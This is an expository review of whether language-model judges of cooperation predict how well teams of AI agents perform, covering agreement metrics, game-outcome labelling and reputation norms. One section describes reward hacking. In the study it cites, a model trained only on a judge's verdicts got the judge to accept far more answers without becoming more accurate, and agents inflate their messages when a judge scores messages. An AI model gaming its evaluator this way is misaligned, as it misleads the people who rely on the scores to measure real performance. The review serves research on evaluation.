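# Do Language-Model Judgments of Cooperation Track How Well Teams of AI Agents Perform?

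## What is judged, and what it is checked against

A multi-agent system is a set of programs that act in one environment, each choosing its own actions based on what it can observe. The programs may be game-playing agents that move around a grid, or large language models (programs that produce text) that can use tools, read one another's messages and divide up a piece of work. The *joint outcome* is what the group as a whole achieves, such as the number of soups a pair of cooks delivers in a video game or the total revenue of a trading team. A program or a payoff rule measures it without relying on anyone's opinion.

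A *judge* is a language model that researchers use to label, rate or compare the behaviour of other agents. It reads all or part of a *trace*, the full record of a run's observations, messages and actions in order. A *cooperation judgment* is the judge's statement about whether, or how well, the agents worked together. It is often a *holistic rating*, one overall score for the quality of collaboration, such as a number from 1 to 5.

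A language model's judgment can be useful even when a program can measure the outcome. Success may be so rare that a weak team fails every time, and then the outcome cannot separate its better attempts from its worse ones. The outcome may also come late. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) cites a company report of runs with up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps, and a single pass or fail at the end of such a run gives very little information about any one step. Some outcomes require a laboratory experiment to observe, and open-ended research may have no answer key. *Mimosa Framework* (Legrand, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which a judge scores each run and its feedback guides the redesign of the team. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the system solved 43.1% of tasks on a benchmark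 with known answers, but most working scientists have no such benchmark for their own problem.

In all these cases the judgment is a *proxy*: it stands in for a quantity that is more expensive or harder to measure. Whether it is a good proxy depends first on what the judge is rating.

### Intent, coordination and performance

People use "cooperation" to mean at least three things: the intent to help, behaviour that fits together, and a good result for the team. For example, two robots might need to get a heavy crate to a loading bay. If both want to help but grab the same end, they have cooperative intent, but their actions don't fit together and the crate doesn't reach the bay. If they are on separate errands and take turns at a narrow door because neither gains from a collision, their behaviour is coordinated, but neither intends to help and the crate doesn't move. If one robot ignores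 the other and drags the crate to the bay alone to earn a bonus, the team gets a good result without cooperative intent or coordination.

Experiments with real agents also show that a more helpful team can perform worse. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of one model a task with no conflict of interest. Each copy held some pieces of information and needed others to finish its jobs. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and they prompted every copy to maximise the whole system's revenue. A program counted the finished jobs and compared them with the total for a scripted, perfectly cooperative team, which completed about 204 in the same twenty rounds. GPT-4.1-mini answered 77% of the requests it received, yet its team reached only 5.8% of the scripted team's total, mostly because the copies submitted only 11% of the jobs for which they already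 held every piece. GPT-5-mini answered 45% of requests and reached 38.6%. A judge that rated helpfulness would probably rank the GPT-4.1-mini team higher, even though it finished fewer jobs.

The same experiment can show where a team fails. OpenAI's o3 reached only 16.9% of the ceiling in ordinary play, but 94.9% once a program answered every request on the agents' behalf, so the model could do the work, but the agents failed to exchange information. Willingness is harder to measure. The smaller o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests in ordinary play, but when a program issued every needed request automatically, its team fell from 50.4% of the ceiling to 17.2%, which Yadav and colleagues attribute to withholding or delay. All of these models date from 2025 or before, and newer ones may well score differently.

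It is easy to find teams that succeed without much cooperation in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, paired four trained agents with human players in two kitchens, one where the cooks must pass things to each other and one where either cook can do the whole job. They counted a hand-off as useful if one cook's action made the other's possible (an onion put down on a counter, then picked up) and the object ended up in the finished dish. Passing an object back and forth did not count. Teams with the agent COLE earned an average reward of 76.21 with 1.89 useful hand-offs where cooperation was optional, and 56.875 with 11.375 where it was required.

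The two kitchens are different problems, so their rewards aren't directly comparable. The ranking of agents within each kitchen is more informative. In the compulsory kitchen, the four agents rank in the same order on reward as on hand-offs. In the optional one, the agent MEP ranks second on reward but last on hand-offs. Four agents is a small sample, but the result makes sense, because cooperation should predict the outcome better when the task requires it.

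A model's coordination can also be stronger than its general skill. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), two models, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, scored a higher percentage on coordination than on the base task.

Some benchmark designers now score collaboration separately from task success. *DecArena* (2026), which tests whether agents can find and use tools that other agents in a network hold, gives separate scores for task success, collaboration quality and efficiency. Its collaboration score averages three checks: whether the agents queried the tools they needed, whether results came back, and whether the agents used those results correctly. It also reports a separate figure for tasks that need a remote tool, since tasks that the first agent can finish alone would inflate the score. *AgentWorld* (2026) similarly argues that success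 rates can be high when one agent does everything and the rest idle. It also argues that holistic ratings are subjective and shift whenever the judge model changes.

None of this makes a judgment of intent or coordination worthless. It does mean that its link to performance needs evidence.

### Agreement and outcome validity

Most of the evidence that researchers offer for a judge compares it with other opinions. *Agreement* is how often a judge gives the same answer as human raters or other judges. The simplest measure is a percentage, which flatters a judge whenever one answer is very common. Suppose that a judge and a human each label 90 runs out of 100 "cooperative". If they picked those runs at random and independently, they would still match on about 82 of the 100 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

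kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two actually match on 85 runs, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, so 85% agreement can be only slightly better than chance.

Correlation with human scores is a weaker requirement than agreement. A judge that rates every run one point higher than a human does would correlate perfectly with the human but never agree. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judge models for both. Thirty-six reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also passed a test of agreement based on kappa. The average kappa between pairs of humans was 0.801.

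*Outcome validity* is how well a judgment predicts the joint outcome. One measure is the correlation between the judge's scores and what the teams achieved. When the outcome is either success or failure, a convenient measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A judge that scores every success above every failure has an AUC of 1, and one that scores at random has an expected AUC of 0.5.

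A judge that agrees closely with human raters may still predict outcomes poorly, because the raters can be wrong about the outcome too. *GAUGE* (2026) studied customer-service-style agents and found that they had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations that a panel rated satisfactory. A judge that reproduced the panel's ratings exactly would have made the same mistakes. Conversely, a judge that disagrees with human raters might predict outcomes better than they do.

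### Ranking teams and scoring single runs

Outcome validity also depends on what one wants to predict. In an invented example, two teams each attempt a task four times, and a judge rates every run from 1 to 5.

| | Ratings of successful runs | Ratings of failed runs | Mean rating | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team A | 4, 4, 3 | 5 | 4.0 | 75% |
| Team B | 1 | 2, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 25% |

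The judge ranks the teams correctly, giving the higher mean rating to Team A, which succeeds more often. Across all eight runs, however, the successes (4, 4, 3, 1) and the failures (5, 2, 2, 3) both have a mean rating of 3.0. The correlation between rating and success is zero, and the AUC is 0.53. Within each team the judge does worse, rating every failure above every success.

This can happen when the judge overrates discussion. Suppose Team A talks more than Team B and is also the better team, so the judge's mean scores rank the teams correctly. Within each team, however, the agents talk most when something has gone wrong. The judge has detected a real difference between the teams, but that difference is useless or even misleading for telling one team's good runs from its bad ones. More runs would not help, because the error is systematic.

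Language-model judges often do better on whole systems than on single items. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) examined judges on mathematics problems with known answers. The judges often picked correctly more than 80% of the time on single items, but still made errors there, while they ranked models by task performance consistently. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, argue that testing a judge on single responses overlooks factors that matter when ranking systems. Researchers therefore have to validate a judge on the task they will use it for, whether that is judging single responses or ranking systems.

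Ranking results can also mislead, because systems that differ widely in quality are easier to rank. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that adding such systems can raise the correlation between two rankings even if the judge cannot tell the best few apart, as choosing between two good teams requires.

The ranking of systems can also depend on which model judges them. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five recent models re-judged 4,000 comparisons among nine systems from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous answers. Every judge agreed poorly with the voters on single verdicts (the median kappa was 0.22). Han and Kim compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of systems alike and −1 when one ranking reverses the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each had a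 tau of 0.89, so they ordered about 34 of the 36 pairs as the voters did, even though their kappas were only 0.27 and 0.30. GPT-6 Luna's tau was only 0.17.

Han and Kim checked the judges against human votes, so their result concerns agreement, not outcome validity. The two cheap judges matched the voters more closely than the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did. Han and Kim take this to show that the cheap judges' preferences resemble those of Arena voters, not that their verdicts are more correct.

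### When the judgment becomes the reward

The judgments discussed so far are measurements, scores that a judge gives a team after it acts. Researchers also use judgments to train agents, which requires much more of the judge.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent acts according to a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into actions, and receives a number called the *reward signal*. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. *Multi-agent reinforcement learning* does this with several agents in a shared environment, often with one reward for the whole team. This makes *credit assignment*, working out how much each agent contributed to the result, a problem. If every agent receives the same reward, one that did nothing is reinforced as much as one that did the work. A judge that scores individual agents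 or messages during the task seems to offer a solution, and researchers had already tried GPT-3 as a source of reward in simple two-player games.

Many training methods compare several attempts by the same policy and reinforce those with above-average scores. For the invented Team A, that means reinforcing the failure rated 5. A judge that ranks the two teams correctly could therefore still train both to fail.

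A second difficulty is that training changes the behaviour under judgment. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as a sum:

score = true reward + bias + noise

Noise tends to cancel over many runs. A judge is biased when it systematically overrates something, such as length. A bias towards length does little harm to a comparison between two teams whose messages are equally long. But a learner can raise its score by writing longer messages, and training will push it to do so if this is easier than doing the task better. This is usually called reward hacking. Zhang's survey lists a version specific to teams, in which agents inflate their messages because a judge scores messages.

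Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the effect on single models solving school mathematics problems. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but no answer key, and its verdict was the only reward. In one pairing, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge. At the start, the judge distinguished that model's correct answers from its incorrect ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.81. After 150 training steps, it accepted 90% of the model's answers to held-out problems, up from 69%, while the share of correct answers went from 61% to 59%. When Wang repeated the training with the true answers as reward, accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so the model had room to improve.

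These judges were small and from an older generation, and a larger one did better. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, acceptance rose less, from 66% to 78%, and accuracy stayed at 61%. One answer that this judge accepted added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The contrast with true rewards is also limited, because an even smaller model, with half a billion parameters, did not detectably improve under either kind of reward. Still, it seems fairly safe to conclude that researchers who train teams on a judge's scores need to keep measuring the joint outcome during training, because an AUC measured beforehand describes the judge on behaviour that training will change.

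### Wording and encoding

A judge's score can also change when the agents' behaviour stays the same. One recurring cause is prompt wording. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges the same items under differently worded but equivalent instructions, and agreement fell on all four tasks, most sharply for ratings from 1 to 5.

The other is *encoding*, or how researchers turn states, actions and messages into the text the judge reads. In *GAUGE*, a judge that was not shown the agent's tool calls gave scores that behaved like satisfaction ratings and overstated success.

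## Labelling the outcomes of two-player games

Judgments about games with known payoffs are the easiest to check, because a short program can compute the right answer. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Reward Design with Language Models*, with text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, as the judge. They wanted to let people describe in words how an agent should behave, and then get that behavior by training the agent on the judge's yes-or-no answers. They were not trying to measure cooperation.

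The prompt has four parts. It opens with a description of the task, such as the rules of a negotiation. Next comes the user's objective, either as a definition or as a few labelled examples. After that the judge reads an account of the episode (one complete attempt at the task), and the prompt ends by asking whether the episode meets the objective. Two small programs, called parsers, connect the judge to the learning algorithm. Parser f turns the episode's states and actions into text. Parser g searches the judge's reply for "Yes" or "No" and turns it into 1 or 0:

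reward = g(judge(task + objective + f(episode) + question))

The agent uses this reward to update its policy and plays again. Kwon and colleagues wrote the encoding f by hand for each task, and the judge can't take account of anything that f leaves out.

### Four objectives with exact answers

The part of the study most relevant to cooperation used four classic games in which two players each choose between two actions, giving four possible outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In Chicken, each wants the other to give way, and the worst result comes when neither does. In Battle of the Sexes, both want to make the same choice but disagree about which. In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

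The judge had to pick out the outcomes that met each of four objectives:

- Total welfare: the sum of the two payoffs is as high as possible.
- Equality: both players get the same.
- Rawlsian fairness, after the philosopher John Rawls: the worse-off player gets as much as possible.
- Pareto-optimality: neither player could get more without the other getting less.

As an example, the Stag Hunt below uses the payoffs from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), with player 1's payoff listed first.

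| Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs | Total | Equal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stag | Stag | 4, 4 | 8 | Yes |
| Stag | Hare | 0, 3 | 3 | No |
| Hare | Stag | 3, 0 | 3 | No |
| Hare | Hare | 2, 2 | 4 | Yes |

"Both stag" has the highest total, 8, so it is the only right answer for total welfare. It is also the only right answer for Rawlsian fairness and Pareto-optimality. Equality has two right answers, "both stag" and "both hare", even though "both hare" gives the pair half as much. A judge could therefore label equality perfectly and still reward a poor joint outcome. Of the four objectives, only total welfare measures the joint outcome directly.

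The prompts for these games differed from the general scheme. To save on queries, Kwon and colleagues listed all four outcomes in one multiple-choice question and asked which ones met the objective, so they never gave the judge an episode to read. They interpreted the replies by hand and stored them as rewards. The prompt included no examples and didn't name the game. They instructed the judge to think step by step, starting by completing a definition of the objective. The judge defined three of the objectives correctly and Rawlsian fairness partly correctly, but applied the definitions less reliably.

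An answer that included any incorrect outcome scored zero. Otherwise it seems to have scored the share of correct outcomes that it named, so "both stag" alone would earn 0.5 for equality. (This reading reproduces all four of the scores that Kwon and colleagues give for random guessing, if the guesser flips a coin for each outcome.)

Labelling accuracy averaged 0.61. When the prompt left out the objective and asked which options the players should select, accuracy was 0.19, not much better than the 0.125 average for random guessing. Stating the objective helped a great deal, but 0.61 is still a poor score on questions that require only adding and comparing small numbers. It may also be slightly inflated, because Kwon and colleagues had tuned the prompt's wording on Battle of the Sexes, one of the four test games.

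### Why the agents did better than their judge

The agents trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels. They chose an outcome that met the objective 88% of the time, compared with 54% for agents trained without a stated objective. Their accuracy was 100% for total welfare and equality, and 75% for the other two objectives.

This is because the judge had to name every correct outcome, whereas the agent needed only one. Suppose the judge names only "both hare" for equality, which is half the correct answer. The agent soon learns that "both hare" gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, so it settles on an outcome that is equal. The same holds whenever the judge rewards at least one outcome and all the outcomes it rewards are correct.

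This stops working if the judge rewards a wrong outcome. If it labels "both hare" as having the highest total welfare, the agent will learn to hunt hares every time, which yields half the available total. If it names one right and one wrong outcome, both earn a reward of 1, and the agent settles on one of them by luck. Extra answers are therefore more dangerous than missing ones when the labels are rewards. *GTAlign* (2025), which trains assistants using game theory, uses a judge that gives a written analysis full marks if it names at least one correct action, even if it also names incorrect ones, unless it emphasises those more. This more lenient rule may be reasonable for marking an explanation, but a learner trained on a list that includes wrong actions could pick one of them.

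The task was also unusually easy because a single agent chose both players' actions at once, so it had four options to try in 500 training steps. Rewarding a team of separate learners is harder, partly because each could aim for a different correct outcome, one hunting stag and the other hare, and they would reach neither.

Kwon and colleagues' other two tasks required the agent to behave well in many different situations, and there the advantage over the judge disappeared.

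| Task | Labelling accuracy | Agent trained on the labels | Agent trained on the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four classic games | 0.61 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Ultimatum Game | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Negotiation | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

In the negotiation task, a moderate drop in labelling accuracy could lead to a much larger drop in the accuracy of the trained agents. When Kwon and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with the much smaller GPT-2, labelling accuracy fell by an average of 15%, but the agents' accuracy fell by 49%.

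Labels with similar accuracy can also produce agents of very different quality. One negotiation style, "versatile", meant never making the same proposal twice. GPT-3 labelled it about as accurately as a small neural network trained on the same examples. But the network reached that accuracy by answering "no" 96% of the time, when the right answer was "no" about 70% of the time. An agent that almost never receives a reward has little to learn from, and the agent trained on the network's labels did much worse than the one trained on GPT-3's.

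### Scrambled payoffs

Kwon and colleagues also tested whether the judge was using the payoffs at all, by shuffling them among the pairs of actions and asking the same questions again. In their usual version of Chicken, each player gets 2 if both choose action 1. In the scrambled version, that pair of actions gives one player 3 and the other 1, and a different pair gives each player 2. The four pairs of payoffs are the same in both versions, and all four objectives depend only on those numbers, so the questions are no harder to answer by calculation.

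Labelling outcomes was harder for GPT-3 when the payoffs were scrambled. Stating the objective raised accuracy by 48% over the prompt without one in the usual arrangement, but by only 36% in the scrambled one. These are almost certainly percentage points, because their average, 42, is exactly the gap between the headline averages of 0.61 and 0.19. The match also suggests that the headline averages pool both arrangements.

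Kwon and colleagues suspect memorisation. The four games are famous, and the model had probably seen them many times in training with the same payoffs attached to the same actions. Scrambling the payoffs breaks that association, so a model that relies partly on memorised answers will do worse.

This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Four games and four objectives make only sixteen questions per arrangement, so a difference of 12 points is about two questions. A preference for the first option in a list would produce a similar result, because the outcome with equal payoffs of 2 comes first in the usual version of Chicken and scrambling moves it. Either way, the judge seems to have relied partly on something other than the payoffs, and shuffling them is an easy way to check for this. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* uses a similar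 control for models that play games by adding a second Battle of the Sexes that swaps which option favours which player.

### Explanations and synonyms

In many tasks the user can't state the objective as simply as "total welfare". Kwon and colleagues studied this with the Ultimatum Game, in which a Proposer offers to split a sum of money and a Responder accepts or rejects. If the Responder rejects, neither gets anything. They trained the Responder to follow rules such as "reject anything below 30%", which the judge had to infer from examples.

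With ten labelled examples, GPT-3 and a small neural network did about equally well. With a single example and a short explanation of its label, GPT-3 remained accurate. Without the explanation, GPT-3's labelling accuracy fell by an average of 31.67 percentage points and the trained agents' accuracy by 28.8. A drop is expected because a single example fits many possible rules. If the example shows only that the user was right to reject 20% of the money, the threshold could be 30% or 60%, or it could be a sum in dollars.

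The task description mattered much less. Removing it raised labelling accuracy by about 8% when the judge had one example with an explanation, and lowered accuracy by 4.4% when the judge had ten examples without explanations.

In the negotiation task, an agent called Alice bargains with a fixed partner, Bob, over books, hats and balls. Each has private values for the items, and both get zero if they fail to agree. Kwon and colleagues varied the prompt for one style, "stubborn", in which Alice kept repeating the same proposal. Labelling accuracy was 0.97 with the original prompt, 0.91 when a synonym replaced "stubborn" (including the rare word "froward"), and 0.93 with different example negotiations. Changing or removing the explanations lowered accuracy the most, to 0.79.

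GPT-3 handled new wording well here, better than one might expect from the rating shifts in *JudgeSense*. But to identify stubbornness in this sense, the judge only needs to notice that a proposal recurs, which is much easier than deciding whether a team deserves a 3 or a 4 for collaboration.

High labelling accuracy in this task is also a poor guide to the joint outcome. Agents trained to be stubborn reached a deal in 82% of their negotiations, compared with 98% for agents trained to be versatile. The judge could recognise stubbornness almost perfectly, but using its labels to reward stubbornness could train an agent that more often fails to reach a deal, leaving both sides with nothing.

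### Following a repeated game

To say whether two players cooperated in a repeated game, a judge has to keep track of what happened in it. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) tested this ability in *Nicer Than Humans*, using models that were playing the game themselves. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players earned 3 points if they cooperated and 1 point if they defected. If only one defected, that player earned 5 points and the other earned 0.

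Most earlier studies assumed that the models understood the prompt. Fontana and colleagues tested this by asking comprehension questions at every round of three games against a random opponent. The questions covered the rules (what is the lowest payoff possible in one round?), the history (what did player A do in round 5?) and the current state (how many points does player B have?). All had exact answers, and most accuracies were between 0.8 and 1.0.

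Llama 2 did badly at counting actions or points when an early version of the prompt listed each round without running totals. Telling it to think step by step did not help, but its accuracy on these questions was nearly perfect once Fontana and colleagues added the totals.

With the totals in the prompt, the model can copy an answer that it previously had to work out, so this result doesn't show that it understands the game better. It is still a good reason for someone building a judge to let a program do the counting and put the totals in the prompt.

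*Indirect tipping* (2026) asked four later models the same kinds of question, and counting was again the weak point. All four gave the lowest and highest payoffs perfectly. When asked how many times a player had chosen an action, Phi scored 0.97, DeepSeek 0.93, Qwen 0.76 and Llama 0.68.

Questions about an opponent's character are closer to a cooperation judgment. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, added two such questions to the earlier list. After each match, they asked the model whether its opponent mostly played tit for tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move) and whether the opponent was forgiving. The second question is close to a judgment of reputation. It is also less exact than it looks, because forgiveness is a matter of degree and a yes-or-no answer depends on where one puts the cut-off.

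Tonini and Galke ran tournaments with three small open models. Across all the comprehension questions, Phi4 did best, Qwen3 was close behind, and Cogito did clearly worse. But Cogito cooperated the most, in 50% to 59% of rounds depending on the tournament's structure, while Phi4 ranged from 13% to 43%. A judge that only counted cooperative moves would therefore have rated it the best partner. Tonini and Galke suggest that Cogito's cooperation came from built-in bias or superficial pattern-matching rather than strategy.

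It is unknown whether the models that understood more also achieved more. Tonini and Galke didn't compare total scores, because players could leave a match early and so played different numbers of rounds.

Chaipat, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, compared a model's judgment of its opponent with how well the model played. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, play against five fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, move at random, tit for tat, and "grim trigger", which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. As the model reasoned about its next move, they interrupted it after each sentence with a multiple-choice question about which strategy it was facing.

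Good judgments usually went with good moves, but not always. Against the random opponent, the model named the right strategy with an accuracy of only 0.26 but put a probability of 0.87 on the best move. Defecting is the best response to a random opponent, and the model tended to defect when it was unsure.

Against tit for tat, the model ended almost half of the rounds with the wrong answer, and these mistakes hurt its score. It increasingly mistook its opponent for one that always defects, so it defected when it should have cooperated. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended in a wrong answer, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it.

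Some of these errors were unavoidable for any judge because the prompt showed only the last ten rounds. If both players defected in all ten, tit for tat, grim trigger and constant defection look the same.

"Best" in this study also means best for the model itself. Once the model recognised that its opponent always cooperated, it began to defect, which is the correct selfish response. With Fontana and colleagues' payoffs, that switch would reduce the pair's total from 6 points a round to 5. An agent can therefore judge another player accurately and use that judgment in a way that makes the joint outcome worse.

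### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of Kwon and colleagues' labelling test on models from 2025 or 2026. A current reasoning model would probably answer the questions easily, so the 0.61 figure is best read as a result about GPT-3.

In the most closely related study, *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 newer models 1,535 stories about high-stakes situations, such as an arms race in autonomous weapons, each with the structure of a simple two-player game. The models chose the action that maximises total welfare 61% of the time on average. The match with Kwon and colleagues' 0.61 is a coincidence, because these models were choosing what to do, not labelling outcomes. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 0.92 in games of pure coordination but 0.09 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it could probably tell which outcome was best for both players but chose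 to defect.

*GT-HarmBench* contains one indirect check on a newer judge, GPT-5.1. The model wrote the stories and their payoffs, then rated whether each had the structure of the intended game, and Cobben and colleagues kept only those with high ratings. A program later confirmed that the payoffs had the right structure in 1,530 of the 1,535 stories they kept. This is encouraging, but GPT-5.1 was checking its own work, and the figure leaves out any sound stories the model rejected.

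*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) asked models to estimate a player's expected payoff in a game instead of assigning a label. The payoff served as a measure of how fair the game was, and for 78 games the study could compare the estimates with a computed optimum. Models without built-in reasoning came closer to the optimum when they could write out their thinking first, but reasoning models came substantially closer still.

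## Judging who deserves a good reputation

People act on reputations. If a group uses a judge's verdicts to decide who deserves help, the verdicts change how much its members help one another, and a verdict that sounds fair by itself can contribute to a group in which hardly anyone helps. By contrast, a judge's label in a game with known payoffs is right or wrong regardless of how anyone uses it.

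Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) tried to work out these effects in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*. They asked 21 language models to judge thousands of small acts of help and refusal, then calculated how much a population would cooperate if everyone adopted one model's way of judging. The study came out in *PNAS Nexus* in September 2026, but none of its models is newer than early 2025. The detailed figures for each model are in the supplement to the preprint of the same title (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025).

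### Four ways to judge a refusal

The study uses the donation game, in which a donor can either accept a loss to give a recipient a larger benefit, or refuse and lose nothing. Helping increases the pair's combined payoff, but a selfish donor would refuse.

When one person helps another and the two meet often, the recipient can return the favour later. In a large population they may never meet again. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) explains that the reward for helping then has to come from third parties who know what the donor did. This is called indirect reciprocity, and it requires a *social norm*, a rule that assigns donors a good or bad reputation based on what they did.

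Under all four relevant norms, a donor who helps a recipient with a good reputation gets a good reputation, and a donor who refuses gets a bad one. The norms differ on what reputation a donor gets after helping or refusing a recipient with a bad reputation.

| Norm | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image Score | Good | Bad |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good |
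| Stern-Judging | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

Suppose Omar, who has a bad reputation, asks Alice for money and she refuses. Under Image Score, she becomes bad because only her action counts. The next person she asks for help may then refuse her and become bad too. Under Simple Standing and Stern-Judging, her refusal was justified, so she keeps her good reputation. Under Shunning, she becomes bad whether she refuses or pays, because Omar has a bad reputation.

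### What the models answered

Each prompt names two people, a donor and a recipient, and tells the model that it previously formed a good or bad opinion of the recipient. It then says whether the donor helped and asks for a one-word opinion of the donor, "good" or "bad". Pires and colleagues combined 240 ordered pairs of first names, two actions, two reputations, nine contexts (such as a request for money) and five phrasings, which makes 43,200 prompts, or 10,800 for each combination of action and reputation. The model's norm is the set of four probabilities given by the share of "good" answers for each combination.

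The models largely agreed about good recipients. Nineteen of the 21 essentially always approved of helping one, and 20 disapproved of at least three-quarters of refusals to help one. The exception, Llama 2 7B, approved of 85% of these refusals because it approved of nearly everything.

On bad recipients they diverged widely. The table gives the share of donors that six of the models labelled good.

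| Model | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient | Closest norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0% | 100% | 3% | Image Score |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 96% | 14% | Image Score |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 100% | 69% | Simple Standing |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 27% | 83% | Stern-Judging |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 46% | 1% | Between Image Score and Shunning |
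| Grok 2 | 0% | 72% | 51% | None |

So Phi-3.5 Mini would almost always give a donor in Alice's position a bad reputation, while Llama 3.3 70B would usually let her keep a good one. Most models fell between Image Score and Simple Standing, and within most families the newer or larger model was closer to Simple Standing. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo approved of 31% of refusals to bad recipients, while GPT-4o approved of 69%. The Llama and Gemma families didn't follow this pattern.

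Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to give a verdict, mostly when the donor had refused to help or the prompt didn't spell out the costs and benefits. Pires and colleagues left those answers out of these percentages. The norms they report for the two models therefore describe only the cases the models judged, which probably aren't typical of the rest.

### From verdicts to cooperation

The second half of the study puts each norm into a standard model from evolutionary game theory. A hundred imaginary people play donation games in random pairs, and a recipient gains five times what the donor gives up. Each person has one of three strategies: always help, never help, or help only recipients with a good reputation. People with the third strategy are *discriminators*. After each game, everyone who wasn't playing judges the donor by the language model's norm.

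Strategies that earn more spread through imitation. One person compares their average payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with this probability:

probability of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × payoff difference))

β sets how strongly payoffs matter. In the main results it is 1, so a person copies someone who earns one unit more about 73% of the time. There is also some noise. People occasionally switch to a random strategy, donors who mean to help fail 1% of the time, and observers record the wrong reputation 1% of the time.

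With three strategies and 100 people, there are 5,151 possible mixes. Pires and colleagues calculated how much time the population would spend in each mix over the long run. Their *cooperation index* is the probability that a donor helps, averaged over that time.

The last column below gives their index for each norm when everyone shares the same opinion of each person. The other figures come from solving their equations for a population made up almost entirely of discriminators, and show how often a person with each strategy would have a good reputation.

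| Norm | Discriminators | Always help | Never help | Cooperation index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stern-Judging | 98% | 96% | 3% | 0.96 |
| Simple Standing | 98% | 98% | 3% | 0.75 |
| Image Score | 34% | 98% | 1% | 0.51 |
| Shunning | 34% | 34% | 1% | 0.24 |

The reputations explain much of the index. Under Image Score, discriminators damage one another's reputations, because anyone who refuses to help a person with a bad reputation gets one too, and other discriminators then refuse to help them. People who help everyone keep their good reputations and earn more, so they multiply. Once they are common, people who never help can profit from their help. Under Shunning, even someone who always helps gets a bad reputation after meeting a recipient who has one, so helping earns very little.

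The reputation of people who always help differs by only two points between Stern-Judging and Simple Standing, but this difference matters in the long run. Under Stern-Judging, people who help everyone are slightly worse off for helping bad recipients, which stops them from replacing the discriminators who keep free-riders in check. Under Simple Standing, almost nothing stops the population from drifting towards helping everyone, and free-riders can then spread.

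Most of the models' norms fell between Image Score and Simple Standing, so they gave an index of roughly 0.5 to 0.75. Only Llama 3.3 70B's norm came close to the maximum. Grok 2's norm also gave high cooperation, although it matches none of the four.

### When people disagree about reputations

All these figures assume that reputations are public, as they would be if a platform kept one central record or if gossip continued until everyone agreed. Pires and colleagues also ran the calculation with private reputations, where each person forms their own opinion of everyone else, so observers may disagree. Llama 3.3 70B's norm, the best one under public reputations, then produced almost no cooperation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which is close to Image Score, produced a moderate amount in both cases.

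The reason is that Stern-Judging turns one disagreement into more. Suppose Alice thinks well of Omar and helps him, but Mei thinks Omar is bad. Mei now thinks Alice is bad for helping him, while an observer who likes Omar thinks Alice is good. The two will then also disagree about anyone they see help Alice or refuse to help her. This can't happen under Image Score, because it considers only whether Alice helped, and both observers saw that she did.

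The equations show how far this goes. Let *r* be the share of people whom a typical person considers good, in a population of discriminators. Ignoring errors, an observer approves of a donor under Stern-Judging only if the two of them agree about the recipient. Either both think the recipient is good, which has probability *r*², or both think the recipient is bad, which has probability (1 − *r*)². So after everyone has been a donor once:

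new *r* = *r*² + (1 − *r*)²

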